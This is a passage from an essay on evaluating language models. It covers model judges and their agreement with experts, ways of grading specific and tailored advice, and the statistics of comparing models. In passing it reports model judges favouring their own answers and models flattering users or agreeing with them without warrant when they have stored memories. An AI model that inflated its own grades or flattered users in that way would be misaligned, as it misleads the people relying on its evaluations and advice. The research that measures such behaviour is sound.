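Hiring experts to judge every answer is slow, so most large benchmarks use models as judges. The usual defence is that models agree with experts about as often as experts agree with each other. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* traces this claim to a 2023 study in which GPT-4 agreed with people on open-ended questions more than 80% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other.

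Raw agreement can flatter a judge, because two graders who say yes to nearly everything will agree nearly all the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance from how often each grader says yes. On *CL-bench Life*, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 93.2% of criteria, but the kappa was 0.72, because about 76% agreement would have come from chance alone.

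*PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, has one of the better comparisons of expert and model grading. Two experts and several models marked the same answers to 101 tasks, criterion by criterion. The experts' kappa with each other was 0.59. Average kappa with the experts was 0.60 for OpenAI's o4-mini, 0.61 for GPT-4.1 and 0.54 for Claude Haiku 4.5. *LexRubric* (2026) reports a similar 0.59 between a small Qwen model and three legal experts. In *ResearchRubrics*, however, the best human agreement was at least 12 points above that of the model judges.

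How closely model judges agree with people depends on the criterion. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five model judges with three people on the same questions about culture. On answer quality, agreement between models and people was 88% as high as agreement among the people. On two more subjective rubrics, it was only 58% and 66% as high. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) found a similar pattern in the marking of Thai bar-exam essays. Three examiners and 26 models agreed well where the rules prescribed how to mark. Where the rules gave no guidance, the examiners split between two coherent readings, and the models overwhelmingly followed the majority one. A benchmark maker who picked the judge with the best agreement would not notice that the minority reading was missing.

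Matching the experts is also a low bar when the experts disagree. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, the model judge's marks were on average within 0.01 points of the reviewers' mean, but the reviewers' marks for one solution typically spanned 24 points. An average that close shows that the judge is neither lenient nor harsh overall, but it could still be quite unfair to a particular model.

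A harsh judge lowers every model's score but may not change their order, so unfairness between models is a greater danger to a ranking. Using different judges for different models would be much worse, because scores can vary widely between judges. In *Evaluating Managerial Implications in Research Papers with Generative Pre-Trained Transformers*, Gianneschi (2025) had six AI systems score the same ten papers with the same rubric, and their average totals ranged from 23 to 38.

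### A judge's preference for its own answers

The most serious measured bias is judges' preference for their own answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested it on criteria that a program could check, so differences of taste could not explain the results. For each judge, they measured how often it passed a criterion that the answer had objectively failed, then divided the rate for its own answers by the rate for answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no favouritism.

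On programming problems, most of the 12 judges had ratios clearly above 1, and GPT-5's was about 20. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so its ratio compares two small error rates. The high ratios could arise without judges favoring their own work, because a model that overlooked a bug when writing a program is likely to overlook it again when grading it. On simple formatting instructions, the ratios were mostly just above 1, and only two were statistically significant.

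No program can check judges' verdicts on HealthBench, so Pombal and colleagues compared each judge with a majority vote of five models. Self-preference bias shifted scores by up to 10 points. GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points, while the two Llama judges graded their own answers more harshly than those of other models. Negative criteria and criteria about communication were the most susceptible to the bias.

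GPT-5 showed a large bias despite being 97% accurate overall, which weakens the main defence of CL-bench's grading. Dou and colleagues had two other models repeat GPT-5.1's marking and took agreement above 90% as a sign that GPT-5.1 doesn't noticeably favour itself. It would be more informative to compare how often GPT-5.1 wrongly passes its own answers with how often it wrongly passes Opus 4.5's.

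The same doubt applies to *PLE* (2026), a set of 85 engineering tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 is both the judge and the top model. In the only harness both models used, it scored 49.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 48.3%. This one-point lead is much smaller than the bias Pombal and colleagues measured for some judges, so it can't show which model is better.

Hiding the names of the models does little to stop judges favouring their own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how eight judges ranked their own medical answers with how outside judges ranked the same answers. Every judge favoured its own. Revealing who had written each answer shrank the bias by about 8%, though the researchers had expected it to grow. Judges also favoured other models from their own family by about the same amount. Removing the rubric made little difference either, and the bias persisted in seven of the eight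 judges. The judges are presumably responding to something in the text itself, which hiding names can't remove.

### Order, length and unstable verdicts

Judges who compare two answers can favour one because of the order in which they see them. Pombal and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and counted it as a tie if the judge picked different winners. This removes the advantage of position but turns many close comparisons into ties, and those are the ones that matter between strong models. Marking each answer separately, as *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) did with an AI dental coach, avoids this order effect. Separate marking has a second advantage when a model is the judge, because Pombal and colleagues found self-preference to be much worse in pairwise comparison.

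Bias toward longer answers is harder to handle because longer answers are sometimes better. Rubrics don't remove it, since an answer that mentions everything is more likely to meet each "must include" criterion. Criteria that penalise irrelevant or false additions help offset this. In pairwise tests, an analyst can add the difference in length to the Bradley–Terry formula and estimate its effect separately from the models' strengths. A simple check is to pad an answer with repetition and see whether its mark goes up.

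A judge can also give different verdicts on the same item. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) found that a judge reversed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items, even with the setting meant to remove randomness. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, the most stable judges gave their most common rating only 70% to 80% of the time. Repeating the judgement and taking the majority reduces this kind of error, but not a bias that recurs every time.

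### Several judges, reference answers and audits

Adding judges from different developers reduces self-preference. Pombal and colleagues found that the majority vote of five models on the formatting instructions was at least as accurate as each judge alone and less biased, though some bias remained. Most of the benefit came from including good judges, and less from mixing model families.

Using more judges doesn't guarantee better grading. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), GPT-5 agreed with the majority of three experts on 75.3% of research plans, while a vote of three models agreed on 69.2%. With 100 samples, that difference could be due to chance, but it gives no evidence that voting helped. One of the other judges, Claude Sonnet 4, disagreed systematically with the experts on some criteria, and a weak judge can change the majority vote.

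Giving the judge a reference answer should make it less likely to overrate answers that merely look good. However, the judge may then mark down a correct answer that takes a different approach. Criteria that state the required facts provide much of the same benefit without prescribing an approach.

The remaining fix is to have people check a sample of the judge's work. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) does this carefully. Three senior physicians who hadn't helped write the rubrics marked 159 answers without seeing each other's verdicts or the judge's. The researchers compared each physician with the other two, bringing in a fourth where those two disagreed, and used the results to set the level the model judge had to reach. But all 159 answers came from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the audit can't show whether the judge treats different models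 equally.

Audits needn't be expensive. *LexRubric* paid about $1.50 per answer for each expert, or $221 in total for 50 answers. They can also correct the scores. Suppose an audit shows that the judge passes a share $t$ of the criteria an answer really meets and a share $f$ of those it doesn't. If the judge reports that a model met a share $m$ of its criteria, the true share is

$$\frac{m-f}{t-f}$$

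With $t$ at 95% and $f$ at 10%, a reported score of 78% corrects to 80%. If the judge passes 20% of the unmet criteria in its own answers, it would report 80% for itself at the same true score, giving itself a false two-point lead. The correction therefore needs separate error rates for each model. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes such rates in the score estimate and lets them vary between kinds of answers.

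### When the judge is weaker than the models

A judge may not recognise the better answer if it couldn't have written that answer itself. The evidence for this is mixed. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) cites one study that found a strong correlation between solving problems and judging solutions, and another that found the two abilities don't necessarily match.

Answers of similar quality are harder to judge. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested 13 models as judges and found that they contradicted themselves roughly three times as often on such answers. Two frontier models usually give answers of similar quality, so a judge's good record on easy comparisons doesn't carry over to them.

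A judge that grades human work well may not grade models' answers well either. In *BenGER*, GPT-5.4-mini passed a test of whether it could stand in for an expert when marking solutions written by people, but failed the test on solutions written by models. For the correctness of the result, the correlation between its marks and human marks fell from 0.76 to 0.62. It may have been misled because models write fluently even when they are wrong. An audit of a judge therefore has to use answers from the models under test.

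Precise criteria solve much of this problem. In *PRBench*, o4-mini matched the experts when marking answers from two stronger models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It didn't need to know more than those models because an expert had already written down what to look for. In Anna's case, a weak judge can easily check whether an answer mentions August 2027. But if the expert who wrote the rubric had also missed the deadline, an answer that caught it would get no credit for that. A rubric covers only the merits its writer foresaw, and as models improve, more of their advantages may fall outside it. Letting graders flag good answers that score poorly on the rubric would at least reveal some of these cases.

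Judges can also use tools. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, distinguishes judges that read an answer and return a verdict from those that reach one through explicit checks. The second kind might run the submitted program, recalculate a spreadsheet or open a report's cited sources. A judge that runs the program no longer has to spot the bug by reading, which should help most where GPT-5 was most biased. No tool can settle whether an argument is insightful, though, and the checks cost money. In one experiment in *Beyond Leaderboards*, even ordinary judge calls cost more than twice as much as the work they were judging.

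Epoch AI's suggestion of borrowing existing human judges is appealing for that kind of question. Judges at the Mathematical Olympiad had decades of practice with a marking scheme for proofs. Other professions offer less reliable grading. German law has a long tradition of marking written solutions, but its reviewers in *BenGER* still differed by 24 points. A benchmark that uses a profession's graders therefore needs several per answer to average out their disagreements.

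Human panels are also hard to reassemble. *EuroExec* (2026), which used people to judge models on executive decisions, warns that a different panel would produce different scores and that adding new models gets harder as the original experts become unavailable. Test makers can reduce this problem by keeping the old answers and mixing some of them, unlabelled, into each new batch. If the new panel scores those answers two points higher than the old panel did, a new model's two-point gain probably reflects the change of panel.

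## Judging whether an answer is specific or generic

Experts who write rubrics for advice often want to give credit for being specific. But "specific" has two meanings, and a grader who confuses them can give credit to the wrong answer.

### Precision and tailoring

An answer is precise if it commits to a narrow claim. "Einstein was born in 1879" is more precise than "Einstein was born in the nineteenth century" because it rules out the other 99 years. An answer is tailored if it would change for a different person or case. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), an article that names GPT-5.6 Thinking as its author, suggests asking whether another user with the same request would have received substantially different advice.

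Whether advice is precise is separate from whether it is tailored to the person asking. "Drink two litres of water a day" is precise, but people give that advice to everyone. "Leave it until the baby sleeps through the night" is vague about the date but makes sense for very few people.

Graders can also mistake correctness, confidence or the mention of personal details for these two qualities. If the right answer is "1879", then "1878" is wrong but just as precise. "Probably 1879" is more precise than "certainly in the nineteenth century", though less confident. An answer can mention someone's job and hometown and still give advice that would suit anyone.

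Length is misleading too, as a case in *Beyond Benchmarks* shows. The assistant had records showing that the user, an AI engineer, usually built and tested things before thinking about selling them. When the user remarked that several people had asked about video work, the assistant proposed service packages and prices. After a complaint, it proposed a production system with storyboards, voice synthesis and quality control. The second answer had far more detail but still assumed that the user wanted to start a business. This is one anonymised conversation, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

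### From chatbot replies to levels of detail

Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) evaluated Meena, Google's experimental chatbot, in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*. They had crowd workers judge whether each reply made sense and, if it did, whether it was specific to the conversation. If someone says they love tennis, "That's nice" makes sense but would fit dozens of other conversations, while a reply about Roger Federer counts as specific. The final score is the average of the share of sensible replies and the share of specific ones.

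The second question was necessary because vague replies can pass as sensible. The researchers built a trivial bot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Workers judged 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a real chatbot model. But they judged none of the bot's replies specific, compared with 39% of DialoGPT's, so DialoGPT had the higher combined score, 51% to 35%.

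Specificity was harder to judge than sense, with workers agreeing 66% of the time on whether a reply was specific and 76% on whether it made sense. Human replies made sense 97% of the time and averaged 86% across the two measures, so only about 75% were specific. A chatbot that was specific in every reply would therefore be less like a person.

Meena's measure mainly shows whether a reply fits the topic. Any tennis fan could have received the reply about Federer, so it is weak evidence that the model tailored its reply to a particular person.

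Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, measured precision instead. They took about 12,000 factual questions and gave each one a list of correct answers, ordered from fine to coarse. For the birthplace of Fiona Lewis, the list is Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex, England. An answer is accurate if it matches any level, and its informativeness is

$$\exp(-\lambda(i-1))$$

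where $i$ is the finest level it matches and $\lambda$ sets how quickly the credit falls. If $\lambda$ is about 0.69, each step down halves the credit, so the three answers score 1, 0.5 and 0.25. A wrong place scores 0. When they checked the lists, Yona and colleagues counted an answer as trivial if someone could give it without knowing whom the question was about. "Earth" is a correct birthplace for anybody.

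### Precise mistakes

This scoring rule always ranks a wrong answer below a vague but correct one, which is right because people act on precise answers. Suppose Anna, the condo owner from the tax example, hears that her tax break lasts "about three years" after she moves out. She'll probably look up the exact deadline. If she instead hears a wrong date, "31 December 2027", she may sell four months too late.

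Ranking the answers correctly doesn't stop a model from guessing, though. Suppose a question asks for a date of birth, and the model has a 60% chance of getting the exact date right, a 95% chance of getting the year right and a 100% chance of getting the century right. If a correct answer earns $v$ points, a wrong one loses $w$ points and the chance of being right is $p$, the expected score is $pv - w(1-p)$. With credit of 1 for the exact date, 0.5 for the year and 0.25 for the century, the expected scores are as follows.

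| Penalty for a wrong answer | Exact date | Year | Century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0.60** | 0.475 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.20 | **0.425** | 0.25 |
| 5 | −1.40 | 0.225 | **0.25** |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, the model scores best by giving the exact date, even with a 40% chance of being wrong. With a penalty of 1, the best answer is the year. With a penalty of 5, it is only the century, even though the year has a 95% chance of being right. A model trained under that last rule would rarely be wrong but would not be very useful.

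The penalty for a mistake should depend on how much harm it would do, which differs between a quiz and a prescription. Test designers can tell models the penalty in advance and report accuracy and informativeness separately, so readers can see whether a model gained accuracy by becoming vague. The "hallucination rate" discussed earlier needs the same safeguard.

Yona and colleagues found that the models of the time tended to give specific answers even when those answers were wrong. In one example, ChatGPT gave three different birthdays for Mark Bils, all in the correct year, 1958. The researchers therefore sampled several answers to each question and kept only what the answers had in common. This raised accuracy by nearly 20 points on average, so the models' precise answers had understated how much they could answer correctly.

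Models can be falsely precise about people too. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, had a model list facts about users from their real conversations. It took a single translation request as evidence that one user was learning French, and a fictional cover letter as evidence that another had five years of marketing experience. An answer that relies on such unsupported inferences may look tailored. To catch this, the judge in *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) extracts every claim a response makes about the user and compares it with the facts the model received. The test includes requests that invite made-up details, such as one for a convincing letter of recommendation.

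### Three answers to one request

Suppose Maya asks an assistant in January how to learn Spanish. Her messages show that she drives 40 minutes each way to work, gave up on two language apps within a fortnight, and took Spanish at school for three years. Her partner's mother, who speaks only Spanish, is coming to stay in June.

Answer A recommends fifteen minutes a day on an app, the most common words first, and Spanish television with subtitles. Answer B recommends the same things, but opens by telling Maya that with her long drive and a visitor coming in June, she'll need to be consistent. Answer C tells her to skip apps, since she has already dropped two, and to play audio lessons in the car. It starts with phrases about meals and family, which she will need in June, and suggests a short weekly call with her partner's mother from April. However, it assumes that she is a complete beginner.

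A grader could use this scale for tailoring:

| Score | Description |
|---|---|
| 1 | The advice would suit almost anyone with the same request, whether or not the answer mentions personal details. |
| 2 | The history changes the tone, the examples or the order, but not what the person should do. |
| 3 | The history changes a minor recommendation, but the main one would suit almost anyone. |
| 4 | The history changes the main recommendation, but the answer overlooks another fact that should have changed the advice. |
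| 5 | The history changes the main recommendation, and the answer takes account of every fact that matters. |

A and B both score 1. B shows that the model found the relevant facts, but Maya would do the same things after reading either answer. C scores 4, and would have scored 5 if it had started above beginner level.

The scale doesn't measure correctness, which needs its own criteria. An answer that told Maya to read flashcards while driving would be tailored to her commute but dangerous. The grader also needs a list of the facts that matter, written before anyone sees the answers. Otherwise, a grader who forgets that Maya studied Spanish in school will give answer C full marks.

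The person who asked the question is a good source for the list of points an answer should cover. LaMP-QA, a benchmark of real people's questions, uses each person's earlier questions as the history. According to *Rubric-Aware On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Personalization* (2026), the benchmark's criteria come from the asker's longer account of what they wanted to know. In *Not Yet in the Profile* (2026), a judge model rates from 0 to 2 how well an answer covers each of these points. As with other rubrics, a long generic answer can score well, so the test also needs a comparison answer written without the history.

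Model judges may become less consistent on scales longer than five points. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three judge models rate 30 samples on scales of five to ten points. All three gave the same score 40% of the time with five points and 13% with ten, and scores varied least, relative to the length of the scale, with five. The researchers didn't try a shorter scale in this test. Xiao and colleagues use pass-or-fail verdicts for four of AlpsBench's five tests of how models use personal history, and a five-point scale only for emotional fit. A tester could similarly break the tailoring scale into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the main recommendation depends on the history, and calculate the score from the answers.

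### Judges that reward a mention

Some benchmarks come close to treating Answer B as the ideal. *Exploring the Potential of LLMs as Personalized Assistants* (Mok, Kim and colleagues, 2025) pairs every question in its dataset with a personalised and a general reference answer. One invented user, a tourism consultant who likes Salvador Dalí, asks for unusual places to visit. The personalised answer tailors its suggestion to the user by recommending Figueres, Dalí's birthplace. When the same user asks what defines surrealism, the personalised answer mentions that they are a fan of Dalí, then gives a description that would suit any reader.

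Zhang and colleagues tested whether people value such mentions. Five models each wrote responses to prompts with and without relevant facts about a user. Three annotators compared the two versions and judged 54.6% of the personalised responses to be no better than the generic ones. Human ratings were only 0.03 points higher on a five-point scale when a response named a personal fact. Several open-weight judge models rated these responses noticeably higher. GPT-5.4 was close to the human annotators, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated responses that named a fact 0.39 points lower. The models that mentioned personal facts most often in their own responses also tended to reward them most as judges.

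The prompts behind the 54.6% figure came from a separate dataset, not from the users whose facts the models received, so for many prompts a personal answer may have added little. The annotators weren't those users either. The figure therefore doesn't show that personalisation fails half the time in ordinary use.

A judge model can rate an answer as highly personalised even when the answer uses no information about the user. In *APM*, Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B 100 ordinary prompts with no user details and told it to write as if it knew the user well. A judge's average rating for personalisation rose from 1.90 to 8.89 out of 10, although its rating for overall quality fell from 8.06 to 6.46. When the judge had a random user profile to check against, the personalisation rating rose only from 4.87 to 5.48.

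Giving the judge the user's records doesn't guarantee good verdicts, though. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), the users were researchers who marked what they liked and disliked in AI-written research reports tailored to them. Four judge models saw the same papers and other context as the users, plus six worked examples, but predicted these reactions no better than a rule that always gives the more common answer.

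### Exchanging the histories

Testers can check for tailoring without asking a judge how personal an answer feels. They take $k$ people with different histories, give the model the same request from each, and collect the answers. The judge then sees one answer and all $k$ histories and has to pick the history that belongs to the answer. If the answers are generic, the judge can only guess, and will be right $1/k$ of the time. With four histories and 100 answers, that means about 25 correct matches, and more than 33 would be unlikely to happen by chance. To compare tests with different numbers of histories, testers can convert the share of correct matches, $m$, to

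$$\frac{m-1/k}{1-1/k}$$

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect matching.

Researchers have used versions of this test for years, mostly to check whether a model plays an assigned character. In *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (2018), people chatted with a partner and then picked the partner's profile from two options. They were right 95% of the time when the partner was human, 72% to 81% when it was a model with a profile, and 51% to 59% for a model without one. *A Persona-based Rate Action Index* (2026) used 17 options, one for each real person the model imitated. When the model had only their biographies, a program identified the right person 13% of the time, compared with 5.9% by chance. On the adjusted scale, that is about 8%, compared with 62% for the best chatbot in the 2018 study.

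Inserted details can defeat the test completely. Answer B mentions a long drive and a visitor in June, so any judge will match it to Maya, although its advice is the same as A's. In the 2018 study, a simple program could tell a model's own profile from a random one by counting matching words, with an error rate of about 1%. The researchers also had people reword the profiles so that they shared no words with the originals. When the same kind of program chose the next line of a conversation from 20 candidates, it was right 41.0% of the time with the original profiles and 20.7% with the reworded ones, no better than the 21.4% with no profile at all.

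One remedy is to reduce each answer to its recommendations before the judge sees it, leaving out names, facts and reasons. B then becomes identical to A, and the judge can't match it to anyone. The judge can still match C to Maya because audio lessons in the car make sense for someone who drives.

A stricter test changes one fact in the history and checks whether the advice changes with it. If Maya took the train instead of driving, a good answer could suggest reading on the way to work, but the advice should stay the same if her sister changed jobs. A model's answers also vary between runs, so the tester needs to repeat the request with the original history. If 60% of the recommendations change when Maya takes the train, but 45% change when nothing does, the new fact accounts for only 15 percentage points.

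The change also has to be an improvement. To check this, the judge can rate each answer twice, once against the history of the person it was written for and once against another person's. A polished generic answer should get about the same rating both times, so subtracting the second rating from the first removes the credit for polish. A tailored answer should get a higher rating against the history of the person it was written for.

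Spohn and colleagues build this kind of cancellation into their scoring. Each simulated user likes some traits in a response, such as persuasiveness, and dislikes others. The score is

$$r = \sum_j p_j J_j$$

where $J_j$ is how strongly the judge finds trait $j$ in the response, and $p_j$ is positive if the user likes the trait and negative if not. The benchmark assigns these signs at random, so each $p_j$ averages zero. A response written without knowledge of the user therefore also averages zero, however biased the judge is. When they applied this idea to the model that only pretended to know the user, it scored 5.42 on a scale with a midpoint of 5.5, and the ordinary version scored 5.52. The method covers only style, and the preferences are arbitrary, so it tests whether a system can learn a user's tastes from feedback rather than whether it understands people.

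Other recent studies swap user histories. *Less Is Personal* (2026) replaces some of a user's records with another user's, chosen at random or matched for content and relevance to the request. Matching is important because a random record may make an answer worse just by being off-topic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) runs 3,298 test prompts with a matching user identity, a mismatched one or none. Testers who want to measure tailored advice could combine these swaps with the matching test and the reduced answers, but this is not an established method.

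### Memories that should stay out of the answer

Sometimes the best answer ignores the history. If Maya asks for the Spanish word for "bridge", her commute is irrelevant. PersistBench, released in February 2026, tests whether models can ignore stored memories. Each of its 500 items has a question and a list of 4 to 16 memories about an invented user. In 200 items, the memories come from an unrelated part of the user's life. In another 200, they contain beliefs or traits that might lead the model to agree with the user instead of answering objectively. The last 100 need the memories, so a model can't do well overall by always ignoring them.

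Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models. In the first two groups, a model fails an item if a judge gives any of its three answers at least 3 out of 5 for inappropriate use of memory. The last group uses one answer per item, and a model fails if that answer leaves out any relevant memory. The table gives failure rates for some of the models.

| Model | Irrelevant memory used (%) | Unwarranted agreement (%) | Useful memory missed (%) |
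|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0 | 59.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4o | 13.0 | 88.0 | 53.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0 | 87.5 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0 | 83.5 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5 | 100.0 | 4.0 |
| Grok 4 | 86.0 | 100.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 91.0 | 100.0 | 12.0 |
| Median of all 18 | 53.0 | 97.8 | 16.5 |

The items with irrelevant memories separate these models well, with failure rates from 4% to 91%. The items about agreement are too hard to separate them, since 12 of the 18 models fail more than 95% of these items. GPT-4o rarely uses a memory in the wrong place, but the last column shows that it also fails more than half of the items that need one. Claude Opus 4.5 has a slightly higher failure rate on irrelevant memories than GPT-4o, but it almost always uses the useful ones.

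These rates are much higher than users would see in everyday conversations. A search program generated many versions of each item and favoured those that made models fail. The researchers then kept the versions that also made other models fail. Counting the worst of three answers raises the rates further. On a single try, GPT-5.2 failed 36% of the agreement items instead of 59%, and Llama 4 Maverick used irrelevant memories in 32% of cases instead of 59%. The judge was also strict, and a person who checked 52 answers from the first group agreed with only 68% of the failures it had flagged.

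The memories cause most of the failures. When Pulipaka and colleagues gave models the memories from a different item, on subsets of 50 items, failure rates fell to between 2% and 20% on the irrelevant-memory items and to between 6% and 42% on the agreement items. In another test, five models received no memories and still failed about 30% of the agreement items, so some of that behaviour is ordinary flattery.

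Filtering the memories more strictly fixes one problem but worsens another. When the researchers passed on only memories whose meaning was close enough to the question, the average failure rate for irrelevant memories fell from 50% to 0%, but models missed useful memories in 97% of cases, up from 20%. Maya's commute, for example, should change the answer to a question about learning Spanish, even though the two aren't similar in meaning.

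### Advice that only one person can judge

Outside judges don't know what someone has already thought of. In *AI for life strategy advice*, an April 2026 experiment, a writer with a doctorate in philosophy gave eight AI tools a description of their own life and five main goals, and asked how to improve the goals. The writer scored the advice from −5 to +5 on whether it offered real insight.

| Tool | Score |
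|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 playing Aiden Cinnamon Tea, a retired chatbot | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a "wisdom teacher" prompt | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 |
| Wisethinking | 1 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.3) | 0 |
| Sybil | 0 |
| Auren | −2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing Aiden Cinnamon Tea | −2 |

The reasons for the scores are more informative than the scores themselves. ChatGPT wrote a detailed audit of each goal and scored 0 because the writer had already considered everything in it. With the wisdom prompt, Sonnet 4.6 noticed a line about inheriting the rights to a father's books and suggested a new project based on them. Sonnet 4.5 also drew on the father, but claimed that the writer's ambition was really a wish to avoid the father's fate. It received a negative score for this false precision about a person. Auren also received a negative score, for its quick verdict that the writer was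 spread too thin.

A single judge can establish that advice was new and useful to them. The writer still valued the insight from the top-scoring conversation weeks later, so at least one available tool could give them advice they found worthwhile.

The scores don't show how anyone else would rank the tools, and they are unreliable even for this writer, who knew which tool had written each response and doesn't report repeating any of the requests. The best score came from a longer conversation in which Sonnet 4.6 drifted out of character, so it's unclear how much the role-play helped. The writer also wanted wisdom more than practical effectiveness, and someone with the opposite preference might have liked ChatGPT's audit. After a reader pointed out that stronger models were missing, the writer tried three and gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 1, Opus 4.7 a 2 and GPT-5.3 with extended thinking a 3.

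The writer would like to see the experiment repeated with many more people and several prompts per model. One person could learn more from their scores by having a friend remove the tools' names, shuffle the answers and include two runs of each tool. If two runs of the same tool differ by three points, a one-point lead over another tool isn't evidence that it's better. The friend could also slip in some advice that a model wrote for somebody else with similar goals. If that advice scores as well as the rest, the person is probably rewarding good writing rather than advice that fits their life.

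## Separating a real difference from noise and test setup

### Richer tasks, but fewer of them

Realistic tasks show more about a model than short questions do, but they cost so much to build and grade that most tests contain few of them. Terminal-Bench, which gives agents jobs to do at the command line, had 89 tasks in version 2.0, and Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* lists 66 in version 4.0. On version 4.0, OpenAI reported 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra and 55.8% for Claude Fable 5.1, a lead of less than one and a half tasks.

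Pass-or-fail marking makes this worse, because hours of an agent's work can yield a single yes or no. A small test of tasks that models often solve still has to meet the same statistical standard as any other, although Wang (2025) grants in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that nobody would object to a sample of one if a model solved an important open problem.

Suppose model A passes 65% of 100 tasks and model B passes 60%. The standard error of the difference is

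$$\sqrt{\frac{0.65\times0.35+0.60\times0.40}{100}}\approx 0.068$$

or 6.8 points, which is more than the lead itself. Even if A really is five points better, B would come out ahead in about one such test in five.

Power is the chance that a test detects a gap that really exists. Testers usually aim for 80% power at the 5% significance level, which means finding a real gap four times in five and a nonexistent one only once in twenty. The number of tasks each model must attempt is then

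$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)]}{(p_A-p_B)^2}$$

Detecting a difference between success rates of 65% and 60% requires about 1,470 tasks per model, assuming separate samples, 80% power and a two-sided 5% significance level. With 100 tasks per model, the power is only about 11%. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed.

### Giving both models the same tasks

That calculation treats the scores as if the two models had taken different exams, so one of them might have had easier questions. If both models do the same tasks, a tester can subtract their results task by task, and the difficulty they share cancels out. With a correlation of $\rho$ between their results, the variance of the difference on one task is

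$$\sigma_D^2=p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)-2\rho\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}$$

If the two models' results on the same tasks have a correlation of 0.6, the variance of the per-task score difference falls from 0.468 to 0.187, and about 590 tasks are enough to detect the 5-point gap. Out of every 100 tasks, both models would pass about 53, both would fail 28, A alone would pass 12 and B alone would pass 7. Only the 19 tasks that one model passes and the other fails help to rank them.

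In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) calculates that the same scores require 1,028 tasks at a correlation of $\rho = 0.3$. Kotawala warns that multiplying the figure from several common calculators by $1-\rho$ gives 515 tasks, about half the correct number. Across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, pairing reduced the number of questions required by a median factor of 2.15.

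Even with paired results, some leads are too small to rule out noise. On FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by only four problems. In the best case for Astra, the models differed on only those four problems. Even then, if the models were equally good, one of them would solve all four and the other none one time in eight.

### Running the same test again

An agent given the same task twice often approaches it differently. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three open-weight models in two harnesses, running each setup ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The gap between a setup's highest and lowest scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Runs still varied at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from the model's output. In one pair of runs, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens and then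 differed by a few words. In one run the agent searched a single file and put its code in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point gap typically takes about 9 runs of each agent, and a 1-point gap takes 36. Repeating the test averages out the variation between runs, but it only shows which agent is better on the test's 500 tasks, and the other agent might do better on a different 500.

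Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, puts both kinds of variation into one formula for the number of tasks:

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K+\sigma_B^2/K)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $K$ is the number of runs per task, $\delta$ is the gap to detect, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are each model's variation between runs, and $\omega^2$ is how much the true gap varies from task to task. Suppose two thirds of the 0.187 in the earlier example comes from variation between runs. Running every task five times then cuts the number of tasks needed from 590 to about 275, but adding more runs can't reduce it below about 195. Those 275 tasks also require 1,375 attempts per model, so repeating runs makes sense when tasks cost a lot to write and little to run.

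Wang found that variation between runs is usually the larger part of the noise, so averaging over runs helps a lot. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions, two typical models had to differ by 11 points to be distinguished from noise without pairing or averaging. Either method alone lowered this to 8 points, and both together to between 2 and 4.

A few runs of one long task are weak evidence of which agent is better. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, running each of six agent-model pairings 52 times. A typical pairing's scores varied more from run to run than the six pairings' averages differed from one another. Comparisons based on three runs put the weaker pairing ahead 28% to 44% of the time, and separating the agents reliably would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Taking the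 best of three runs did produce a better program, so repeating a task can help a user even when the runs are too few to rank the agents.

### Variation that more questions cannot remove

If a judge model tends to favour one of the models under test, adding questions won't average that out. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured this with 350,000 judgements. With one judge and an unlimited number of questions, a test's reliability approaches

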